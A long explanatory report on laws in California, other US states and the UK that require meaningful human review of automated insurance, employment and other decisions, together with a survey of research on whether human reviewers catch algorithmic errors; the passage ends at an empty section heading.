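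Fines later in 2026 followed the same pattern. Blue Shield had to pay $800,000 for delays in resolving complaints (California Department of Managed Health Care, *California fines Blue Shield of California $800,000 for delaying resolution*, 2026). In November the department fined Blue Cross for failing to provide timely behavioural health care to a ten-year-old (Velie, *California fines insurance company for not arranging out-of-network treatment*, 2026). A regulator can often prove a delay from two dates in a file, which is much easier than proving that a review was nominal.

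A patient can also ask for an independent medical review, in which outside clinicians decide whether the care is necessary. If they side with the patient, the plan must carry out their decision promptly. Becker's Payer Issues reports that in April 2025 the state fined Anthem's Medicaid plan $550,000 because it missed a five-day deadline for doing so and delayed a patient's care by 59 days.

Like other individual appeals, this review could get the man with back pain his scan without revealing that the plan's physician had read only the draft. He would also have to request it himself, and few patients challenge refusals. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, said that health insurers nationwide denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2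 per cent of them.

A later Californian bill, SB 363, would use the results of these reviews to penalise plans. The version summarised by LegiPlex, a website that tracks legislation, would make a plan liable if more than half of the independent reviews against it ended in a reversal. Refusals that the plan withdrew after a patient asked for a review would also count, so a plan could not protect its record by withdrawing them. Like the similar proposal in Congress, the bill would not require the state to prove how any clinician had worked. But a plan with only three reviews in a year could exceed the limit by losing two, and two reversals would be weak evidence about its other refusals.

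### How other states have written the rule

More than a dozen states now have laws on AI in health coverage decisions. Seven of them passed such laws in 2026, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an article by RISE, a company that runs conferences for health insurers. Most of these laws require a clinician to make or approve refusals of coverage. They differ more in what regulators and patients can find out.

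A 2025 Texas law lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect a company's use of automated review systems at any time. California's regulators can also conduct inspections, but these are useful only if the regulators know which companies to inspect.

Washington's law, in force since 11 June 2026, addresses this by requiring insurers to report each year on refusals that AI helped to produce. If one insurer reported five times as many as a similar competitor, the regulator would have a reason to ask why. The figures would be more informative if insurers also reported how often human reviewers overrode the AI.

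Utah's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires refusals to rest on the reviewer's "independent medical judgment". This wording comes closer than California's to barring a plan from pressing its physicians to agree with the software. Insurers will also have to publish their approval and refusal rates and tell patients that they use AI, so patients should know about the software before they decide whether to challenge a refusal.

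Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state laws he had seen require a person to sign off on AI's decisions without specifying what that means. He expects reviewers to become lazy over time and accept what the computer suggests. California's statute is open to this criticism, but less so than a law that only forbids AI to be the sole basis of a refusal, because it lists what the clinician must consider. A regulator can therefore ask her about the patient's history and the doctor's recommendation.

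Insurers object to having to follow many different laws. A representative of non-profit health plans told KFF Health News that complying with state and federal rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. A company that operates in ten states may need ten sets of disclosures, but the differences are mostly in paperwork, because a clinician who properly reads each file would probably satisfy the central requirement in all of them.

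### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states with "excessive" regulation.

The order does not itself cancel SB 1120. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the power to displace state law generally comes from Congress and that a legal challenge to the order would very likely succeed. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* agrees that an executive order can't pre-empt state laws, but says the threat of federal lawsuits puts real pressure on states. A state might decide not to pass or enforce a law if it expected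 to spend years defending it.

In 2026 the administration asked Congress to pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving states free to enforce general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. KFF says it is unclear which laws on health coverage would survive. Other proposals in Congress would strengthen the human reviewer's role. One House bill would forbid insurers to presume AI output is valid and would require a licensed professional to evaluate the patient independently, according to Skeete in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*. Insurers would also have to disclose any use of AI when they notify patients of a refusal.

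If Congress displaced state AI laws, California's older rule would be more likely to survive than the provisions SB 1120 added, because it applies to every refusal based on medical necessity and does not mention software. The state could still punish a plan whose physicians exercised no judgment, as it did with Cigna. But it might lose the power to inspect plans' software, and a plan that used no physician could again argue that a computer program is not an "individual".

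## Newer UK and California rules that define human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does not specify how much a human reviewer must do, and California's SB 1120 does so only for health insurance. Three newer rules make a broader test of human involvement legally binding. The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22, California's privacy agency has issued regulations on automated decisions, and a California statute, SB 947, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees.

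### What the UK changed

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO, the UK's information regulator, had long interpreted Article 22 this way, but only in guidance. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

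The larger change is that the new articles generally allow significant decisions in which no human takes part, as long as the controller has safeguards. Article 22C requires the controller to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old article allowed such decisions only under its three exceptions. A British bank therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a loan contract, although it still needs a lawful basis for using the applicant's data.

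Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data. An employer that automatically dismissed people based partly on their health records would need their explicit consent. Without consent, the dismissals would have to serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for using data.

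Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A minister could help the people affected by ruling out reviews by staff who see only a score, or harm them by declaring such reviews sufficient.

The Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer could have rejected a recommendation but never opened the file, the decision would count as automated under Article 22A but not under this test. The test for the police is similar to Article 22A. They can skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful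 human involvement.

### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In mid-November the ICO still described its guidance on the subject as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, so organisations have had only a draft to help them apply the new test.

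Much of the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) follows the 2018 European guidelines on the reviewer's authority and competence. Under the draft, the reviewer should also consider the data and factors behind the decision and act before it takes effect.

The draft is more specific about arrangements that fall short. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because the designer works before anyone knows whom the decisions will affect. The ICO also advises organisations to record how the human took part in each decision.

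One of the ICO's examples is less demanding than its criteria. In the example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. It does not say whether the manager asked why the employee was late or looked at anything except the clocking-in data, so an employer could cite the example to defend a fairly superficial review.

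Under the draft, software that only applies a simple rule also does not make a decision. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has already made the decision, and the till carries it out. An employer might argue that a rule to dismiss anyone who is late ten times works the same way. If that argument succeeded, software could send the dismissal letter without anyone reading the file, and the employee would have no rights under Article 22C. The argument would fail for software that scores or evaluates the employee.

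The ICO has also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers told the regulator that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, in practice, the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training requires a review of every candidate, but the manager concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the same manager properly reviewed the greens.

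This means an employer can't defend one rejection by pointing to the care it took over another. The ICO told employers either to give every candidate meaningful human involvement or to accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

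Because the UK now permits automation, an employer has less reason to pay someone to click "reject". But claiming that the click was meaningful still saves work, because an employer that admits the decision was automated must explain the result to each person and deal with challenges. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the explanation should cover the factors in that person's case and whether profiling played a part. The employer has up to a month to act on a challenge, or three months if the case is complex. Someone dismissed by software could therefore go a month or more without wages before a human looks at the decision.

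### Objections in Parliament's inquiry

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining whether British law protects people from harm caused by AI. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the committee in November 2025 that the Act and the government's wider approach had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". This is a fair description of the change to the ban, but the definition of human involvement is now firmer than it was.

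The committee's September 2026 report focuses on the quality of the review. According to Crick's summary, the committee believes a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective opinion, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. The ICO's draft criteria do not mention independence. An employer could move closer to the committee's standard by having managers read an employee's file and form a view before they see the score.

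The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also warns that people often don't know AI is being used in ways that affect them. The committee heard about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), it wants a new law requiring organisations to disclose and explain their use of AI systems with significant effects. Such a duty would help a worker whose employer wrongly claims that a manager made the decision, since Article 22C entitles her to an explanation only if the decision was solely automated.

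The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its regulations on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the state office that reviews new regulations approved them in September. Businesses must comply with the duties on this technology from 1 January 2027, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

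The regulations apply to technology that uses personal information to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. Section 7001 requires the human reviewer to meet three conditions. She must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision. She must review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. And she must have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

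The second condition is the most demanding. In its draft, the ICO asks a reviewer to consider the data behind the decision, while California also requires the reviewer to look at relevant information that the software never used. A bank employee who checked that the software had added up an applicant's debts correctly would still fail this condition if she ignored a letter showing that he had repaid one. The definition does not set a minimum time for the review or forbid a business from penalising staff who disagree with the software.

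If a business meets all three conditions, its software falls outside the definition. Otherwise, if it uses the software for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, hiring or dismissal, it must notify people beforehand, generally let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the software in their case. It can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Narrower exceptions cover some decisions on hiring, work allocation and pay. Like a British employer, the business can have a person review every decision or offer a review afterwards to those who object.

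As under the GDPR, the business first judges whether its reviewers meet the conditions. If it wrongly decides that they do, people may not know that software was used. California's privacy agency and attorney general can enforce the duties, but individuals can't sue over them.

### Relying solely or primarily on software

SB 947 applies to public and private employers from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers systems based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. The law bars employers from using such a system to break labour, safety or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it. Its rules on human review cover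 only discipline and dismissal.

An employer "shall not rely solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The statute does not define "solely" or "primarily". On a natural reading, an employer relies solely on a system if nothing else contributes to the decision, and primarily if the output is the main reason but a person or other evidence also plays a part. If a supervisor had already decided to dismiss someone after repeated complaints from colleagues, and a low productivity score merely supported that decision, the employer would not have relied solely or primarily on the score, so it would not have to corroborate the score or tell the employee about it.

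A dispute about Amazon shows why the ban on sole reliance may be hard to apply. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its productivity system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post on the new law, reports that Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone and said supervisors could override the process. An unused power to override would probably not be enough under SB 947, because the employer would still have relied only on the system, but it would satisfy the British test for the intelligence services.

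A reviewer can corroborate an output thoroughly, using the supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews that the statute lists as possible evidence. But the statute also lets the reviewer use only the data "collected or used to produce" the output. If a faulty scanner recorded only half the parcels a warehouse worker handled, the software would give her a low score, and a reviewer who checked it against the scan log would find that they agreed, because both contain the same error.

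Under the statute, the employer can't use the output to discipline or dismiss the employee if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", or if the employer can't corroborate it. The reviewer can therefore block the use of a score even if her job description gives her no power over dismissals. The statute does not require her to have any particular training, independence or time.

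SB 947 gives reviewers less certain protection from punishment. It forbids retaliation against employees who exercise their rights under it, allege a violation or help to enforce it. This would cover a reviewer who told the state that her employer had ignored her conclusion, but a reviewer who lost her bonus for rejecting too many scores would have to argue that rejecting them helped to enforce the law.

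An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and give a contact for questions. The employee can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an earlier one entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of that data. The copy would have been more useful to the warehouse worker, who might have spotted hours when the scanner recorded nothing.

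### Who can enforce SB 947

The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations, order temporary relief during an investigation and go to court. Public prosecutors, such as district attorneys, can also bring cases, but employees can't. An earlier version would have let employees sue for damages and required the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law. The final text only authorises the Commissioner to do so.

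Once somebody has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. The employer must demonstrate either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice, and can't simply assert that a manager had the final word.

A drafting slip might weaken this rule. It applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the other rules on human review refer to discipline and termination. Legislators removed "deactivation", meaning the closing of a gig worker's account, from the rest of the bill and seem to have missed it here. An employer could therefore argue that the burden never shifts in a dismissal case. The argument looks weak because the same sentence requires proof about the "termination decision", but a court may have to settle it.

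The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Amazon told The Verge that it had dismissed about 300 full-time staff at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in roughly a year. If a California employer dismissed that many people without a human check, and each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalty would be $150,000. The statute also mentions punitive damages and legal fees in cases brought by the commissioner or prosecutors, so such a case could cost an employer much more.

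### What employers and unions argued

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". SB 7 would have made employers tell workers in advance which systems they used, whereas SB 947 requires notice only afterwards and only for the employees affected.

Employers' lawyers still found the new law burdensome. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes significant new obligations on top of existing regulations. According to SmarterArticles, Danielle Ochs of the law firm Ogletree Deakins told the Guardian it was unrealistic to expect employers to go through ten steps for each tool. The overlap between rules may be a bigger burden than the number of steps. An employer that gives the notice SB 947 requires is excused from similar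 notices under most other state laws, but not from the privacy agency's regulations, so a large company has to apply two different definitions to the same dismissal.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the aim was "That bosses should have souls." The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted human oversight to prevent abuses as employers turn to AI for productivity and savings, according to the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Unions can negotiate their own rules through a collective agreement, which can replace the statute if it expressly waives the statute and protects workers from algorithmic management.

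Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, pointed out that only the government can enforce the law. An employee who receives the notice and believes the corroboration was a sham can complain to the Labor Commissioner, but has to hope the commissioner takes up her case.

### One dismissal under three rules

Suppose a company has warehouses in Leeds and Fresno, California, and is large enough for California's privacy regulations to apply. In both, software scores workers on scanning speed and idle time and recommends dismissing the lowest scorers. At each site, one of them is a woman whose scanner was faulty for two weeks. The scan log does not show the fault, but her personnel file contains her report of it. The likely result depends on what her manager does.

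| What happens | UK Articles 22A to 22D | California privacy regulations | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the recommendation | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with notice, explanation and an opt-out or appeal | Forbidden |
| The manager only compares the score with the scan log | Probably solely automated, so safeguards apply | No human involvement, so the same duties apply | Probably allowed, with a notice afterwards |
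| The manager reads the whole file and agrees | No safeguards required | No duties for this technology | Allowed, with a notice if the score was the main reason |
| The manager finds the score misleading but has no power to stop the dismissal | Solely automated unless someone else reviews it properly | No human involvement unless someone else reviews it properly | The company can't use the score |

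SB 947 is the strictest of the three when nobody reviews the recommendation and the most lenient when the manager only checks the log. By checking the log, he used the data behind the score, which counts as corroboration under SB 947. The privacy regulations also require him to consider other relevant information, which includes her report about the scanner. The Fresno company could therefore comply with SB 947 but still breach the privacy regulations if it did not notify her before using the software.

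The result in Leeds is less certain. The manager looked at the data behind the recommendation, as the ICO asks in its draft. But he checked only that the numbers matched, without considering whether dismissal was appropriate, and the ICO would probably treat that as a rubber stamp. The score is also a form of profiling, so Article 22A requires anyone judging his involvement to consider how much the decision depended on the score.

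If the manager reads the whole file and still agrees, the woman in Leeds is not entitled to an explanation under Article 22C, and the woman in Fresno has no right to information under the privacy regulations. SB 947 still entitles the woman in Fresno to a notice if the score was the main reason for the dismissal. The company may argue that it did not rely primarily on the score because the manager weighed everything in the file, but it would have to prove this.

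In the last case, suppose only a regional director can stop a dismissal, and he follows the scores without reading the files. The company in Leeds can go ahead if it provides the safeguards, and the privacy regulations likewise do not forbid the dismissal in Fresno. SB 947 does forbid the company to use the score, because the manager it chose to corroborate the score found it misleading. The company could still dismiss the woman for another reason, and Californian employers generally don't need to give a reason. If the company claimed it had another reason, the manager's conclusion would be important evidence that the score was the real one, but SB 947 does not require him to write that conclusion down.

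## Studies of whether reviewers overrule wrong recommendations

Laws on human review assume that a person who can overrule a system will do so when it is wrong. But a warehouse manager's power to override a score does not help a worker with a faulty scanner unless the manager notices that the score is misleading. Researchers have tested the assumption on recruiters, lenders, judges, military cadets and social workers. The results are mostly discouraging, though a large trial in child protection found that people and software made better decisions together.

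### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance and ten concerned controversial American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty documents restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

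Green first objects that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption. People are bad at judging whether a prediction is accurate, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. He found that the documents on meaningful input broadly expected a reviewer to be able to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. California's privacy agency has since made three very similar conditions binding.

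Green doubts that meeting these conditions would improve decisions. Judges and other officials who can override an algorithm often do so in harmful ways. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system. The job itself is part of the difficulty, because an agency usually buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

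Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had relied on it, although the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to introduce the system.

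Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Developers would first test members of the public in a laboratory, then the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them before the agency could use the algorithm. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring its staff after the algorithm was in use.

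None of the policies he examined required such tests. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argued that human oversight should be used only where there is proof that it prevents harm in the case at hand. The experiments could work equally well for a private insurer, but the vote is harder to transfer because city councils don't approve the software of insurers such as UnitedHealth.

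### Recruiters and lenders with a biased system

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the largest experiments on this question. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan.

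The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

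Participants who received the warning were no more sceptical than the group with the fair system. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so the recommendations had fairly little influence.

The systems' recommendations still changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men when they had no system. This preference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair system did not remove bias over nationality.

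The override rate in this experiment was about 45 per cent. An inspector who saw only that figure would probably conclude, correctly in a sense, that the reviewers were thinking for themselves. The researchers describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, and tended to follow the generic one when its recommendations matched those preferences. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system.

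The experiment also shows how hard it can be to define a wrong recommendation. The generic systems predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair ones, scoring above 91 per cent against 84.5 per cent. A recruiter who overrode the generic system to avoid discriminating might have chosen someone who did fewer sums. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether, under the AI Act, an employer's reviewer has to accept the provider's idea of fairness. If the reviewer and the provider define fairness differently, they may disagree about whether an override corrected a mistake or caused one.

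The finding about employers comes from later interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. They saw their role as representing their company, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. The experiment did not compare participants who had instructions from an employer with participants who had none, so it can't measure how much such instructions change the override rate. Thirteen volunteers is a small group, but their answers are some evidence that employees will not use their authority against their employer's wishes.

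EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, was published after the AI Act became law. It concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### How strongly advice affects officials and others

Recommendations had a stronger effect on American bail judges, who decide whether defendants go home before trial. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise the number to between 65 and 70.

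This measures the recommendation's influence on judges, and some of the extra lenient decisions may have been right. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the algorithm recommended release. She may therefore follow a recommendation she doubts, which is different from failing to notice that it is wrong.

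The effect looks smaller across the wider research. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk scores in criminal justice, finds that their effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions is "modest or nonexistent". One explanation is that people drift back to their old habits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who did so after first adjusting to a risk tool's recommendations. Testing reviewers in a system's first month may therefore be a poor way to predict how they will respond to it in the second year.

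Some studies measure how often people accept plainly wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public responded to AI advice on an identification task. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The estimates adjust for differences in the groups' performance in practice, experience of AI and beliefs about it. They don't show whether military training made the difference or whether the academy attracts more careful people.

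Most people in both groups therefore rejected the bad advice, but the tasks were easy. If software in a benefits office made 1,000 obvious mistakes and caseworkers missed 18 per cent of them, about 180 claimants would lose money.

Professional experience does not always help reviewers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study of recruiters in which the more experienced ones benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better. Researchers call this "falling asleep at the wheel". It raises a doubt about laws that treat a reviewer's qualifications as a safeguard, because well-qualified reviewers may be more likely to stop checking a good system.

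The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight is either largely conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) says that experiments with online workers often fail to capture what real decision-makers know and how their institutions work. Two studies of people doing their actual jobs largely avoid these weaknesses.

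### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large US mid-Atlantic city. Between 2016 and 2020, an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18 per cent of cases. They rejected 54 per cent of recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of recommendations to release.

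The researchers asked whether these overrides reduced misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. The law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. To be fair to lenient judges, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

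This comparison is incomplete because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on the court's practice of assigning judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so extrapolating slightly from their results gives an estimate for the whole group.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing at random. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

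The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted when a different defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and became more likely to detain low-risk people afterwards.

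Overrides can also make decisions less fair. Green cites several studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so that introducing the scores widened racial gaps in detention.

These results do not show that judges would do better without the algorithm, since every judge in the study had it. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. More time might have helped, although the best judges had the same reports and short hearings.

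### Social workers with a risk score

The strongest evidence in favour of human discretion comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal to foster care, but only for families chosen at random. They did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions when it was available.

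Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers investigated about the same share of families. The workers did not simply send investigators to the children with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that having the score meant they didn't need to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed, such as who now lived in the home.

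Workers with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, whom the control group had investigated at unusually high rates. The researchers advise caution about this finding because Black children were only about 4 per cent of the sample. The gaps in harm between richer and poorer children and between ethnic groups roughly halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

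The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done, and concluded that workers with the tool probably did better, both in protecting children and in treating families equally. That conclusion depends on their model, whereas the 21 per cent reduction comes from a direct comparison of the two groups.

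Several differences may explain why the social workers did so much better than the judges. The social workers knew what the caller had alleged, information the algorithm did not have. They decided in teams of about five and discussed each family. The tool also gave them a number rather than a recommendation, so the trial does not show how often they would have caught a wrong recommendation.

The trial complicates Green's case against human oversight but supports his proposal to test it. The county compared outcomes to learn whether its staff could use the tool well, which few of the organisations described so far seem to have done. But a strict ban on using an algorithm before there was proof that staff could use it well would have prevented the trial. The ban would have to allow a limited trial once Green's laboratory tests had gone well.

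### Three reasons for a low override rate

Suppose caseworkers in three benefits offices override a program's recommendations to refuse claims at the same low rate. In the first office, the program is almost always right. In the second, the caseworkers miss many of its mistakes because they trust it. In the third, they notice most of its mistakes but approve the refusals because their manager counts overrides against them.

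Staff in the first office would catch planted errors, which would distinguish it from the other two. A researcher could then tell those two apart by giving the caseworkers an anonymous test that their managers can't see. Staff in the third office would now report the errors, while staff in the second would still miss them. In practice the causes mix. The recruiters paid less attention because the system was good, so a program that is nearly always right may produce the automation bias that lets its rare mistakes through.

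The first office has no problem for a legal grant of authority to correct. Such a grant does little in the second office, because the caseworkers already have the power to override and see no reason to use it. Changing how they work is more promising. Green reports that people used algorithms better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. A law could require that order, which would probably do more than the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

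The law can do most in the third office, but only if it constrains the manager. A statute that merely permits the caseworker to override repeats her job description. She needs protection from penalties and from targets like the one naviHealth reportedly set for its staff. One design principle in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is that overriding must not hurt the careers of staff who are measured by how many cases they process.

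Even that protection would not remove the pressure Albright describes, which comes from fear of public blame. Giving a judge clearer authority to depart from an algorithm might increase this fear, because the decision would plainly be hers if the defendant reoffended.

### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Defenders of human review reply that catching errors was never its only purpose. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act that shares its main title with the child protection study, treats accountability, empathy and the absence of bias as parts of fairness. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, note that people may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable even if human decisions are worse. Levitina warns that automated decisions can reduce people to data points and threaten their dignity. The European Commission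 raised a similar concern in 1990, that people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves.

The argument can justify some loss of accuracy. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear him before sending him to jail, even if an algorithm predicts misconduct slightly better. Someone who accepts this should also accept the additional misconduct, which in the bail study was about 24 more cases per 1,000 releases. Some of those cases are new crimes, whose victims had no say in the tradeoff.

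But the reply holds only if the reviewer really considers the person. In the bail court, judges typically asked defendants no questions and had usually decided before the hearing began. Most of those defendants got neither a more accurate decision nor much of a hearing. A caseworker who signs refusals without reading them offers the claimant no empathy, and, as in Detroit, she may be held accountable for a system she did not choose.

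Green draws a different conclusion from the same values. He thinks that if a decision depends heavily on individual circumstances, people should make it without an algorithm unless the algorithm is trustworthy and careful research shows that it helps them. For the housing benefit claimant, this might mean that a caseworker reads the file without any mark from the algorithm.

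## How a nominal review can be proved and punished under each law

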